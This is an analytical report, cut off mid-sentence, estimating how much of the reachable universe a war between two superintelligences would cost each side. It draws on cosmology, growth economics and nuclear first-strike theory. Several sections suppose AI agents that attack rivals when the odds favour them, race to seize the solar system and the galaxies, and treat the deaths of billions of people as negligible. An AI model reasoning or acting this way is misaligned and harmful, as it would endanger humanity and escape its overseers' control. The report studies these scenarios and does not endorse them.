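# How much of the reachable universe an early war between superintelligences would put at risk

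## The agents, the prize and the two answers

A superintelligence is an AI system far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, gives a similar definition. A superintelligence could, for example, design a rocket factory, write the software that runs it and negotiate for the land, each better than the best human specialist could. Suppose that two superintelligences exist on Earth, and that each has plans for the matter and energy of distant galaxies that leave little room for the other's plans. They might fight before either has sent anything out of the solar system. The question is how much of the universe, as each side values it, such a war would put at risk.

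In this report, a superintelligence counts as an agent, meaning something that chooses actions for their results. Its goals may be its own or those of an owner, such as a company or a government. As of December 2026, AI systems already act as agents on long tasks, but rival superintelligences do not yet exist. Nobody knows what goals they would have, so the whole argument is conditional on the goals set out next.

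### What the agents value

A resource-linear agent values resources in direct proportion to their quantity, so the ten-billionth galaxy is as good as the first. It therefore values a gamble as much as getting the gamble's average outcome for certain. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, describes an AI with a 50 percent chance of seizing the universe. If that AI is resource-linear, humans would have to offer it more than half of the universe to keep it from trying.

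Most people are not resource-linear about money, and AIs need not be either. The same paper recommends training AIs to prefer a sure $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. A resource-linear agent would take the gamble, because it is worth $50 on average. The paper also acknowledges that real AIs' preferences may be messy and depend on context.

The agents also value a galaxy settled ten billion years from now as much as one settled tomorrow. This is a demanding assumption, because most of the prize takes billions of years to reach. According to *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021), a study of the physical limits on spacefaring civilisations, a traveller at the speed of light would need 30 billion years to get to half of the reachable galaxies and 60 billion to get to 90 percent of them. An agent that cared only about the next thousand years would be fighting over the solar system and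 some nearby stars, and even mild discounting of the future gives such nearby targets more weight relative to distant galaxies.

### The prize

The expansion of space is accelerating, so nothing launched from Earth today could ever reach galaxies more than about 16.5 billion light years away, though some of them are visible through telescopes. The reachable universe is everything within that distance. Ord calls it the affectable universe, and other writers call it the cosmic endowment. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 percent of those in the observable universe, and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars.

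Twenty billion is an upper limit. Spacecraft with a top speed of a tenth of light speed could reach only a thousandth as much matter, since volume grows with the cube of distance. Alien civilisations may also get to some of it first. The limit depends on the standard model of cosmology, and Ord warns that a universe whose expansion did not accelerate would need a new analysis. Most of the reasoning about war, though, depends only on fractions of the prize, so a smaller total would not change it.

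### Two answers

One answer is that a war on Earth would do too little damage to matter to anyone whose ambitions are cosmic. Ord puts the sunlight that falls on the Earth at about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts and all the starlight in the reachable universe at about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, so the Earth receives about 5 parts in 10³⁰ of the total. The whole output of the Sun is one part in 10²⁰. Two superintelligences could wreck every city, mine and power station on the planet, and a survivor could rebuild and still claim practically all of the galaxies. Rebuilding would take time, but each year of delay would put only about one part in 5 billion of the galaxies out of reach.

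The other answer is that everything could be lost in the war. When it breaks out, neither side owns any galaxies. Each has only a chance of getting them, which depends on computers, factories, launch sites and copies of the agent itself. These are all on one planet, within range of the other side's weapons, so the small battlefield that makes the damage look trivial also leaves them all exposed. If an attack destroys everything one side has there, its chance falls to zero permanently. Ord notes that a civilisation with independent settlements across many planets, stars and galaxies is much more robust to disaster, in the way that a species outlasts its individual members. An agent still confined to Earth has no such protection.

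The cheap-war answer measures what happens to the galaxies, while the total-loss answer measures what happens to an agent's claim on them. Which one is right depends on whether war eliminates an agent, by destroying either every copy of it or its ability ever to regain a share. If a war could neither eliminate a side nor leave it permanently behind, the cheap-war answer would be correct by a huge margin. If every war ended with one side gone, the loser would lose everything it had hoped for and the winner would get it.

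### Where the question comes from

The idea that a claim on the future matters more than its starting date goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). The paper begins with a calculation that seems to support haste. The Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If advanced technology could get 10⁴² computer operations per second out of each star, and simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ per second, the supercluster could run some 10³⁸ minds at once. Each century of delay in settling it would then forgo about 10³⁸ human lives, or 10²⁹ every second. A more cautious estimate, with no simulated minds and only ten billion biological people around each star, still gives a loss of more than 10¹³ potential lives per second.

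Avoiding the risk of never settling space still matters more than settling it soon. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people could realistically cause or prevent delays of only years or decades. Bostrom estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. By existential risk he meant the risk of an event that annihilates Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtails its potential. The order of magnitude follows from galaxies' lifespans, since 1 percent of a billion years is 10 million years. Ord's figures would justify an even longer delay, because the reachable universe takes about 50 million years to shrink by 1 percent.

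The argument assumes that value adds up across lives and that later lives count as much as earlier ones, though Bostrom allows both conditions to be loosened somewhat. A resource-linear agent with a long horizon meets the same conditions, except that it values galaxies instead of lives.

Bostrom's argument concerns humanity as a whole. A utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible does not mind who settles the galaxies, so long as the lives there go well. But when two superintelligences with their own goals compete, each cares which of them does the settling. If one is destroyed and its rival settles everything, the loser's share is zero, exactly as if all intelligent life had died out. The closest comparison in Bostrom's essay is the "person-affecting" utilitarian, who cares mainly about people now alive and so wants them, and not just humankind, to survive to settle space. Each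 side in the war faces something like a private existential risk, so Bostrom's exchange rate applies to it too, and an extra percentage point of elimination risk is about as bad as tens of millions of years of delay.

The military half of the question comes from American nuclear strategy in the late 1950s. A first strike is an attack on a rival that has not yet attacked. A second strike is retaliation with whatever survives a first strike. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, complained that most commentators confused the ability to strike first with the ability to strike second. He was answering a journalist's claim that a country with ten thousand nuclear missiles would still be mad to attack one with ten hydrogen bombs and ten old bombers. Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombers would probably never take off. Even if they were kept at ten separate sites in very strong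 shelters, he put the odds of any given one surviving the attack at around one in a million. Deterrence depends on the force that would survive an attack, and the size of the force beforehand can be a poor guide to that.

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether fear of a first strike could by itself push two rational players into war. A condition for a stable balance, given in Schelling (1980), is that neither side can use a first strike to destroy the other's ability to strike back. Gunfighters in the Old West did not meet this condition. Either man could kill the other, but the one who shot first would probably live, so each had a reason to shoot first.

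Whether two superintelligences are in the gunfighters' position depends on how they arrange themselves. If one of them runs in ten data centres and its rival knows where all ten are, it may be able to launch a powerful first strike but unable to strike back after being attacked. If it also has a few hidden copies with their own weapons, an attacker can no longer count on escaping retaliation.

Wohlstetter also argued that an attacker could survive a thermonuclear war, which many people believed would mean extinction for both sides. He pointed out that Russia had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered extremely well, and that Soviet planners might under some conditions expect to lose considerably fewer. This reasoning applies even more strongly to a resource-linear superintelligence, for which the whole Earth is a negligible fraction of what it could gain.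 Soviet leaders had cities they wanted to keep, so a threat to those cities carried some weight. The superintelligence would have almost nothing on Earth to protect except its own survival and its means of leaving. Deterrence would have to threaten those, because a threat to wreck the planet would barely affect its decision.

Hendrycks and colleagues have since applied Cold War deterrence to AI. In their scheme, governments concerned for their national survival discourage one another from seizing AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. Applying deterrence to the AI systems themselves, with galaxies at stake, is a further step.

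### Keeping account

Let the whole reachable universe be 1. An agent's share is the fraction that it ends up controlling, from 0 to 1. For each side, a war has three possible outcomes: it wins, it survives in a weaker position, or the war eliminates it and its share is 0. In a mutual elimination both sides get 0. Write *d* for the fraction of the prize that physical damage and delay remove. What a war is worth to a resource-linear agent is then

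expected share = (1 − *d*) × (chance of winning × share after winning + chance of surviving weaker × share in that case).

Elimination adds nothing to the sum. The agent compares the result with the share it would get by keeping the peace.

In this example, agents A and B are equally strong, and each would take half of the universe if they stayed at peace. The chances and shares below are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured anything like them.

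| How the war ends | Chance | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins and eliminates B | 30% | 1 | 0 |
| A wins, B survives in a weaker position | 15% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B wins, A survives in a weaker position | 15% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B wins and eliminates A | 30% | 0 | 1 |
| Neither survives | 10% | 0 | 0 |

A has a 40 percent chance of ending with nothing, but its expected share, ignoring *d*, is 0.45, only 0.05 below what it would have had in peace. The whole loss comes from the last row, in which both agents are eliminated. In the other rows the war only redistributes galaxies between the agents, and since the odds are even, A's possible gains cancel its possible losses. A loss of 0.05 is about a billion galaxies. If the war delayed settlement by a century, *d* would be about 2 in 100 million. The risk of mutual elimination reduces A's expected share about five million times as much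 as that delay would.

"At risk" can therefore mean either the chance of losing everything or the average loss. A has a 40 percent chance of losing its entire claim, and on average it loses a tenth of that claim. A cautious agent would focus on the 40 percent chance, but a resource-linear agent decides by the average.

With uneven odds, gains and losses no longer cancel. Suppose A could attack first, with a 70 percent chance of taking everything and a 30 percent chance of being eliminated. The attack is worth 0.7 to A and peace is worth 0.5, so A would attack at B's expense, despite the serious danger of total loss.

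Replacing the invented numbers with better ones means converting damage and delay into a value for *d*, estimating the share left to a side that loses its lead but survives, and estimating the chance of elimination. These estimates can then be used to compare striking first with waiting, to check whether a growing rival makes an early attack worthwhile, and to test how much the result depends on the assumed goals and time horizon. The last step is to consider what would make a first strike less attractive. Nobody appears to have published the whole calculation. Cosmology provides good figures for the losses from delay, but estimates of the chances of victory, survival and elimination rest on analogy and assumption.

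## Turn the physical damage into a share of the universe

Suppose the war leaves one agent and no rivals. The survivor can still settle the reachable universe, except for a fraction *d* lost because of the war. Nearly all of that loss comes from delay, because galaxies move out of reach during the years the survivor spends rebuilding.

### What a year of waiting costs

Gravity holds each cluster of galaxies together, but the space between clusters is expanding. A galaxy in another cluster therefore recedes while a spacecraft travels toward it, and more distant galaxies recede faster. The spacecraft can reach a galaxy that starts close enough, but if the galaxy starts too far away, the gap eventually grows faster than the spacecraft can close it. In the standard model of cosmology, the expansion keeps accelerating, approaching a rate at which distances double every 12 billion years, so a galaxy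 that is out of reach now will stay out of reach.

The edge of the reachable universe is now about 16.5 billion light years away, and it will be about one light year closer for anything that leaves next year. Reducing a sphere's radius by one part in 16.5 billion reduces its volume by three times that fraction, or one part in 5.5 billion. Ord rounds this to the one part in 5 billion given earlier, which is about three galaxies a year. Nothing that leaves Earth after that can reach those galaxies, though the galaxies themselves are undamaged.

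In the table below, the figures from a million years upwards are Ord's. The first two rows apply his yearly rate to shorter delays.

| Delay before settlement starts | Reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| Ten years | 2 parts in a billion |
| A thousand years | 2 parts in 10 million |
| A million years | 0.02% |
| Ten million years | 0.2% |
| A hundred million years | 2% |
| A billion years | 20% |
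| Ten billion years | 80% |
| 150 billion years | all but the 55 galaxies of the Local Group |

The Local Group is the small collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and gravity will keep it within reach however long the agent waits. A slower fleet, such as one limited to 2 percent of light speed, could reach far less of the universe, but each year of delay would put about the same percentage of that smaller region out of reach.

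### Three wars

Nobody knows how long a superintelligence would need to recover from a war, so we can only assume a recovery time and estimate what share of the reachable universe would be lost to that delay.

In a short war, the survivor might lose most of its data centres and power stations and need ten years to recover. That delay would put about 30 galaxies out of its reach, or 2 parts in a billion of the reachable universe.

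A worse war might leave the surviving superintelligence with a few machines in a bunker and no industry to supply them. If it then needed 1,000 years to restore mining, chipmaking and rocketry, it would lose 2 parts in 10 million of the reachable universe.

The worst case that still counts as survival is a collapse lasting a million years, about three times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. It is hard to see what would hold a superintelligence back for so long. Perhaps all that remains is a dormant archive, which can do nothing until somebody finds it and switches it on. Even then *d* is only 0.02 percent. That is several million galaxies, but an agent that does not discount the future should accept the loss if doing so lowers its chance of elimination by more than 1 in 5,000. In the invented example of the previous section, the 10 percent chance of mutual elimination cost each side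 500 times as much as this collapse would. (Delay this cheap also leaves plenty of time for negotiation.)

Waiting also wastes starlight, because stars keep burning while nobody collects their output, but this loss matters little. Ord notes that stars radiate less than 0.1 percent of their mass as light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 percent of its mass as energy. An agent that learned to use black holes, or a similarly efficient source, would lose little from the light that escaped before it arrived. Even an agent that depended on starlight would take billions of years to reach most galaxies, so a delay of another million years would add little to the light it missed.

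### The matter in the Earth

A war might also scatter or spoil matter that the survivor could have used. An upper limit is easy to work out. The Earth has about 3 millionths of the mass of the Sun. The reachable universe has at least 10²¹ stars, and their average mass is half the Sun's, so together they come to at least 5 × 10²⁰ Suns. If the war somehow removed the entire planet, the loss would be

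(3 × 10⁻⁶) ÷ (5 × 10²⁰) = 6 × 10⁻²⁷

of the matter in stars. At Ord's rate of one part in 5 billion a year, the survivor would lose as much by setting out a nanosecond late.

The true figure is even smaller. The number of stars could be a hundred times higher, and most ordinary matter is outside stars, although much of that matter is gas that may be too thin to use. Weapons also don't make matter disappear. After a nuclear war, the iron, silicon and uranium would still be on the planet, but in places where they are harder to reach.

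### Machines, and why compounding does not rescue them

The serious physical loss is equipment. At first sight this loss seems enormous, because growth compounds. If each factory can build another, one factory becomes about a million after 20 doublings, so destroying the first seems to destroy them all.

For a survivor without rivals this reasoning fails. It can still get to a million factories, but it starts from fewer and arrives later. The delay is

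time per doubling × number of doublings needed to regain the old capacity.

Suppose that capacity doubles every two years. A war that destroys 99.9 percent of it sets the survivor back ten doublings, or 20 years. A war that leaves only a billionth sets the survivor back 30 doublings, or 60 years, and the delay loses about one in 100 million of the reachable galaxies. If capacity instead doubles every 20 years, the same destruction causes a delay of 600 years and loses about one in 10 million. Because growth compounds, even severe early damage loses only a small share of the galaxies, as long as enough capacity is left to start growing again. This estimate would not hold if a rival kept growing in the meantime, because the survivor would then be behind.

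*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) works through an example of such growth on Mercury. Automated machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels. They mine the surface, launch the material into space and turn it into solar collectors, which orbit the Sun and beam power back for more mining. The calculation assumes that the collectors deliver a third of the energy that falls on them, a tenth of the delivered power goes into lifting material, and each batch takes five years to process. On those assumptions, the machines dismantle the planet in 31 years, removing most of its mass in the last four. By then the collectors form a Dyson swarm, a cloud around the Sun that captures most of its light.

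### Launching the probes

Once a Dyson swarm is in place, sending a probe to every galaxy within range is quick. Armstrong and Sandberg imagined a 30-gram replicator that could land on an asteroid, build copies of itself, and then build whatever else was needed. Most of the probe carrying it is fuel for stopping at the destination. In their fusion-powered version, each probe weighs 15 tonnes at launch and flies at 80 percent of light speed. Two probes go to each of 762 million galaxies, in case one hits dust. Launching the whole fleet takes about six hours of the Sun's output, including the energy wasted in the collectors and launchers.

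None of this machinery exists, and the 30-gram replicator is the boldest assumption. Armstrong and Sandberg based it on nature, where a one-gram acorn can build an oak. Their cautious alternative is a 500-tonne replicator, taken from a detailed 1980 design. Launching that payload would take 11,400 years of the Sun's output. But a delay of that length would lose only about 2 parts in a million of the reachable universe, so the argument about war doesn't depend on the 30-gram figure.

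### Speed is worth more than time

The need to stop limits a probe's speed. The probe has to carry its own braking fuel, and the amount required climbs steeply with speed. Braking a 30-gram replicator from 80 percent of light speed takes a fusion rocket of nearly 14 tonnes, while braking it from 99 percent takes a fusion rocket of more than a billion tonnes. A faster probe therefore needs a better rocket, so Armstrong and Sandberg matched each speed to the rocket that made it practical.

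| Launch speed | Braking rocket | Mass of each probe | Galaxies within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 116 million |
| 80% of light speed | nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 762 million |
| 99% of light speed | antimatter | 5 kilograms | 4.13 billion |

Armstrong and Sandberg's totals are lower than Ord's 20 billion partly because they counted only bright galaxies, so the ratios are more useful. An agent that travels at 80 percent of light speed instead of 99 percent can reach 82 percent fewer galaxies. A delay in departure would have to last about ten billion years to cause the same loss.

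The loss is this steep partly because the probes coast, and the expansion of space gradually slows them. Ord's rule that volume is proportional to the cube of speed assumes ships that stop along the way and accelerate again. For such ships, the same drop in speed loses 47 percent, which is still as much as they would lose by waiting several billion years. If such a fleet is 1 percent slower, it loses 3 percent of its galaxies, as much as it would by waiting 150 million years.

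A war would therefore do far more harm by permanently slowing the survivor's ships than by delaying them, but it is not obvious how it could slow them permanently. If the fighting destroyed the knowledge of how to make antimatter, a survivor without rivals could spend a thousand years relearning it. By Ord's cube rule, even a million years of research would make up for the delay if it raised the top speed by 0.007 percent. Lost knowledge therefore counts in *d* as a little more delay. The speed figures matter more for an agent that launches in a hurry, with whatever rockets it has, because it fears attack.

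### If someone else is already out there

Ord's rate assumes that the galaxies stay empty while the survivor rebuilds. If another civilisation is expanding towards them, the survivor may also lose some of them to it by waiting. In *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, Olson (2017) modelled two civilisations that spread outwards at the same speed, each keeping every galaxy it reaches first. The younger one starts when it sees the older one begin. Because the light has taken so long to arrive, the older civilisation is by then much larger than it looks.

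Olson's formula can be used to calculate how much volume a civilisation loses by delaying its expansion. If two civilisations are 3 billion light years apart and expand at 90 percent of the speed of light, the younger one ends up with about 6 percent of the volume it would have had to itself. Each further year of delay reduces that remainder by about 3 parts in a billion, some fifteen times the rate in an empty universe. A ten-year recovery would reduce it by 3 parts in 100 million, and a million-year collapse by 0.3 percent. A closer neighbour would increase these losses, and two neighbours on different sides could hem the younger civilisation in completely.

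Astronomers have found no such neighbour. If one exists unseen, it has probably already taken most of the reachable universe, and the agents would lose that share whether or not they fought. If recovering from a war took years or centuries, the extra loss from the delay would still be tiny.

### If dark energy is fading

Cosmologists are less sure than they were a few years ago that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating. They call whatever drives the acceleration dark energy, and in the standard model it is constant. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a survey run from a telescope in Arizona, tests this by mapping millions of galaxies to measure how fast space expanded at different times.

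In 2025 the DESI team combined three years of its data with measurements of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026) reports that the combination favoured changing dark energy over constant dark energy at 3.1 sigma. If dark energy were constant, chance alone would produce a 3 sigma mismatch about once in 400 tries, and physicists usually wait for 5 sigma before announcing a discovery. Adding exploding stars, which serve as distance markers, gave 2.8 to 4.2 sigma, depending on the catalogue.

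Results from 2026 are mixed on whether dark energy changes over time. Forero-Sánchez, Novell-Masot and colleagues (2026), in *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO*, found weaker evidence for change after adding information about how galaxies cluster in threes. The DESI data alone agreed with constant dark energy. Adding the microwave background gave a 2.8 sigma preference for change, and adding a reanalysed set of supernovae as well raised it to 3.1 sigma. *SPT-3G D1* (2026) found that two of the three main supernova samples, combined with the other data, now give less than 3 sigma. But Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, reported further evidence of change from a larger supernova catalogue.

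Specialists disagree about the DESI result. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans as "very convinced" by it and the cosmologist George Efstathiou as confident that the team has misinterpreted it. The signal stays near 3 sigma and changes with the choice of data, so it is a reason to check how other cosmologies would affect *d*, but it is too weak to replace Ord's figures.

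If dark energy fades but the expansion still accelerates forever, the reachable universe remains finite and the loss from delay stays roughly what Ord estimated.

If space keeps expanding but the expansion stops accelerating, delay would do less harm. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) explains that a limit on how far a signal can ever travel exists only in a universe whose expansion accelerates. Without that limit, no galaxy would become permanently unreachable, and starting late would only delay arrival. The reachable universe would also no longer be a fixed total of which an agent could own a fraction. Ord suspects that it would still be finite in practice, because most matter may decay before anyone reaches it and other civilisations would claim their own regions.

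The third possibility is collapse. *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas, 2026) fits a simple model in which dark energy has recently begun to weaken. Given the chosen data and starting assumptions, there is a 93.8 percent probability in this model that dark energy eventually turns negative, which would halt the expansion and pull everything back together. A different model could give a very different probability. A collapse would still set a deadline, as would the opposite fate, a "Big Rip", in which dark energy grows until it tears galaxies apart.

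If there is a deadline, each year of delay uses up part of the time left. Suppose 20 billion years remained. A ten-year delay would use up half a billionth of that time. The volume a fleet can cover grows roughly with the cube of its travel time, so the share of volume lost might be three times as large, or 1.5 parts in a billion. Ord's rate gives almost the same answer. A ten-year delay would lose us as much as 1 percent only if the end came within about 3,000 years, and a universe still expanding at today's rate cannot collapse that quickly.

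### What the sum leaves out

All these figures measure the agents' losses. A war could kill every person on Earth and still leave *d* at 2 parts in a billion if the surviving agent needed only ten years to rebuild. The calculation leaves out the deaths because an agent that values only its share of the galaxies has no reason to count them.

Even a resource-linear agent that wants galaxies only so that people can live in them might treat the deaths of everyone alive today as negligible, provided that it could still create new people later. If it expects ten billion people around each star, as in Bostrom's more cautious estimate, it is planning for at least 10³¹ people at a time. The eight billion alive today are less than one part in 10²¹ of that number. The agent would give their deaths something like full weight only if it cared about the people who exist now, or if its owners did and had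 made it share their concern.

The two sides would fight over power stations, chip factories and communication lines, which everyone else also depends on for water and food. If those systems failed and billions of people starved, neither side would lose a noticeable part of what it was fighting for.

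## Work out what a lost lead does to a survivor's share

Those estimates assumed that the war left one agent with no rival. If both agents survive, one may be growing while the other rebuilds. The one that had to rebuild can then end up with a tiny share of the universe.

How much of its share a survivor loses depends on how unevenly the damage falls. Suppose that A and B each start with one unit of industry, and a war destroys half of each. They are still equal, and they have lost only the time it takes to rebuild. Suppose instead that the war destroys a tenth of B's industry and none of A's. Total damage is much smaller, but B now has 0.9 units out of 1.9, or 47 percent. Depending on how the two industries grow, that gap can stay as it is, close, or widen until B has almost nothing.

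### Three patterns of growth

If both industries grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between them never changes. B still has 47 percent of the total after a thousandfold expansion.

If B can copy A's technology, the gap closes, because copying a technology is usually much easier than inventing it. This is partly why China and Japan grew faster than the United States for long stretches of the twentieth century.

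If growth is superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, the gap widens. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that this could happen once machines can do all mental and physical work. An economy could then spend its output on building more workers, who would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. The article illustrates this with the equation

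Y = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y is output at time t, Y₀ is output at the start and k sets the pace. Under this equation an economy's growth rate is k times its current output, so the larger economy always grows faster. The table applies it to A and B with k = 0.01 and time in years. A's growth rate starts at 1 percent a year and B's at 0.9 percent.

| Year | A's output | B's output | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
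| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 47% |
| 50 | 2 | 1.6 | 45% |
| 90 | 10 | 4.7 | 32% |
| 99 | 100 | 8.3 | 8% |
| 99.9 | 1,000 | 8.9 | 0.9% |

B's share falls little in the first 50 years. Most of the collapse comes in the ten years before year 100, when A's growth rate climbs from 10 percent a year to more than 100 percent. The formula gives A infinite output in year 100, so it can only describe growth until resources or new ideas run out. B's remaining share depends on how much A grows before then. If A's economy can only grow tenfold, B keeps 32 percent, but if it can grow a thousandfold, B keeps less than 1 percent.

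Nobody knows whether growth would follow such a curve. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect human-level AI to speed up growth very much.

B's lag looks much smaller in years, because B reaches every level of output about 11 years after A does. (With exponential growth and a two-year doubling time, the lag would be under four months.) In an empty universe, B would lose about 2 parts in a billion of the reachable galaxies by starting 11 years late. If both economies eventually hit the same ceiling, B would reach it 11 years after A, and the two would be equal again. So a slower recovery can make B lose a large part of the universe only if A uses the interval to take things that B can't get back.

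### Trade, suppliers and copying

Forethought was writing about countries and raised several objections to its own argument. They carry over to superintelligences with some changes.

Trade can keep a leader from outgrowing its rivals. Economies that trade with one another grow as a bloc, so a country with a quarter of world output cannot outgrow the rest if the rest trade among themselves. It would need more than half. The article suggests that the United States might get there, since Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the American share from about 25 percent to about 70 percent. If A and B own all the industry on Earth, B has nobody else to trade with. But if A has 40 percent, B has 36 percent, and humans and other AIs have the remaining 24 percent, B and the others could form a bloc with 60 percent of output and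 outgrow A.

The others might also hesitate to join A. Forethought imagines a hundred people with equal shares of the economy. Once 51 of them have outgrown the other 49, 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who expects this may refuse to join the first coalition unless its members can commit not to do it again.

Another objection is that no country is self-sufficient. Advanced chips depend on machines and materials from many countries, and Forethought supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. The leader would still be ahead, and would soon make up the loss if output was doubling every year or faster.

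The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that rivals could copy the leader's technology. OpenAI made its reasoning model o1 easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how performance rose with computing power. Rivals can also train models on the outputs of an AI that a company sells, and take apart any chip or robot they obtain. If American AI systems ran German factories, the new machines would be in Germany, along with any machines they went on to build. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

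A single superintelligence would find that effort easier than a country full of competing companies would. Forethought makes a similar point about a single company. But B is also a superintelligence, and it may need only one captured robot, or a good look at A's factories, to work out how A builds its robots. Copying would probably narrow the gap after a war between agents of similar ability, but it takes time, and A might need only a few years.

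If the war destroyed B's machines but left its knowledge intact, B might even rebuild faster than A could grow. Forethought considers a company with $1 trillion of equipment in a world that has $400 trillion. If the company's equipment doubled every month, it would be worth $512 trillion after nine months. Forethought first thought that a doubling time of about a year was more realistic just after AI reached human level, but later decided that faster growth was more plausible. By the same reasoning, A could come out of a war with most of the world's factories and still lose its lead within a year to a rival with much better designs.

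### Taking the solar system

Forethought's second argument is that an agent with a temporary lead could use it to claim the solar system, and would then keep that lead after everyone else had caught up in technology. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever collected the rest would have far more power than everyone on the planet combined. This argument does not depend on superexponential growth.

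It is unclear how large a share the leader would get. A country with 60 percent of the world's output might take 60 percent of the solar system, or it might take nearly all of it if early arrivals could keep others out. Forethought leaves the question open. If shares are proportional to industry, B's 47 percent of industry gives it 47 percent of the Sun, and the war has reduced its share by only 3 percentage points.

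The post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* gives reasons to expect a less equal result. In its model, a self-expanding array of solar collectors, like Armstrong and Sandberg's, grows about 80-fold in its first four years and 150-fold in its first five. A rival that started four years after a $500 million project would therefore have to spend $40 billion to catch up, and might not be able to launch that much equipment. The leader could also put its collectors closer to the Sun and shade the rival's. The rival could respond by building even closer, until the collectors got too hot to work.

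One reader of the post doubted that any capable rival would wait even a year to start, when everyone could see that growth was exponential. Another thought Earth had room for so much growth that one side might win before anybody went to space. The post gives an agent only about a 20 percent chance of being able to hide such a project, for example by passing it off as asteroid mining. After a war, though, B might see exactly what A was doing and still lack the rockets to follow.

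### Head starts on the way to the galaxies

Suppose A and B send probes from the same place at the same speed, and each galaxy belongs to whoever reaches it first. If A launches a month before B, it reaches every galaxy it has aimed at a month earlier and can claim them all. Launching probes to nearly all the reachable galaxies might take only hours of the Sun's output, so a month's delay could lose B nearly all of the reachable universe, while a lone survivor would lose a quarter of one galaxy from the same delay.

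A faster fleet can cancel a head start. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, gives the condition for a late launch to arrive first:

L × (1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d,

where L is the distance in light years, v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the earlier and later fleets as fractions of light speed, and d is the delay in years. Say that A leaves at 0.95 of light speed and B follows a million years later at 0.99. The bracket comes to 0.0425, so B overtakes A after about 23.5 million light years. That is a long way by the standards of our own galaxy, but the edge of the reachable universe is 700 times farther. If A never sends anything faster, it keeps only the volume inside the overtaking point, which is about 3 parts in a billion of the total. (The formula ignores the expansion of space, which makes little difference over 23.5 million light years.)

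If A had a ten-year head start, B would still overtake it after only 235 light years. Rushing to launch slow ships is therefore nearly useless against a rival who will soon have faster ones. According to Sandberg, it's worth waiting a year to gain one billionth of light speed on a journey of a billion light years. Sensible rivals might both wait until their technology stops improving.

A head start matters more once both fleets are near the limits of physics. By the same formula, a fleet with a million-year lead stays ahead to the edge of the reachable universe if the later fleet is faster by less than about 0.006 percent of light speed.

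If A and B leave at the same time with equally good technology, Sandberg expects the side with more resources to win, because it can send probes of the same mass to the same places and put more energy into each. Suppose B can put nine times a probe's own mass into building and launching it, and A, with its larger industry, can put in ten times. If the launcher turns mass into energy perfectly, as Sandberg assumes, B's probes travel at 99.4 percent of light speed and A's at 99.5 percent. Over a billion light years, A's probes arrive about 1.2 million years earlier, so B gets nothing even though it has 47 percent of the resources.

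B can do better by concentrating its effort. If it gives up a fifth of the galaxies, it can spend 12.5 percent more than A on each of the rest and arrive first at all of them, which would give it 80 percent of the universe. As Sandberg points out, if A knew of this plan, it could concentrate its own effort in the same way and still win. Each side therefore has a reason to hide its targets and to choose them partly at random.

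When this secrecy keeps each side from seeing the other's plans, B's share is almost in line with its resources. Suppose A sets its spending on each galaxy at random, with every amount from zero to twice its average equally likely. B's chance of winning a galaxy is then proportional to what it spends there, up to A's maximum, so its whole budget can win at most 45 percent of the galaxies. B can also guarantee itself 45 percent by abandoning a tenth of the galaxies at random and setting its spending on the others as A does. But if A can see where B's probes are going before it commits its own, B may get nothing.

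Dust and radiation also help the weaker side. At very high speeds, a grain of dust hits a probe like a bomb and thin interstellar gas becomes a beam of radiation, so beyond some point using more energy adds no useful speed. When both fleets have reached that limit, arriving first is largely a matter of luck. A side with more resources can then launch more probes, each of which gives it another chance to arrive first.

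Sandberg also describes how a much weaker side could overtake a stronger one. In his example, one group has 80 percent of a solar system's resources and sends a probe at 0.83 of light speed to a target 200 light years away, where it arrives after 240 years. The other group can manage only 0.55 of light speed and would need 361 years. But if it first settles nearby stars and uses their resources to build a faster probe, it can get there in 214 years. It wins if it spends between 7 and 40 years gathering resources. This works only because the stronger group left the nearby stars unclaimed, which Sandberg calls a major strategic mistake, and a superintelligence is unlikely to make that mistake.

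### Whether latecomers can take galaxies by force

So far we have assumed that a galaxy belongs to whoever arrives first. If a latecomer could conquer it, the early race would matter less, and B could take its time rebuilding and attack later.

Sandberg assumes that conquest isn't worthwhile, because a defender that can turn matter into energy can burn its resources before an invader gets them. The invader would then have used up its fleet and gained nothing. The threat to burn resources is credible for a resource-linear agent, which gives up nothing by burning a galaxy that it is about to lose anyway.

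In a 2026 video for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin sets out a longer argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Millidge imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light years apart. Each galaxy is controlled by a civilisation that has invented everything useful and uses the energy of all its stars. The attacker has three kinds of weapon.

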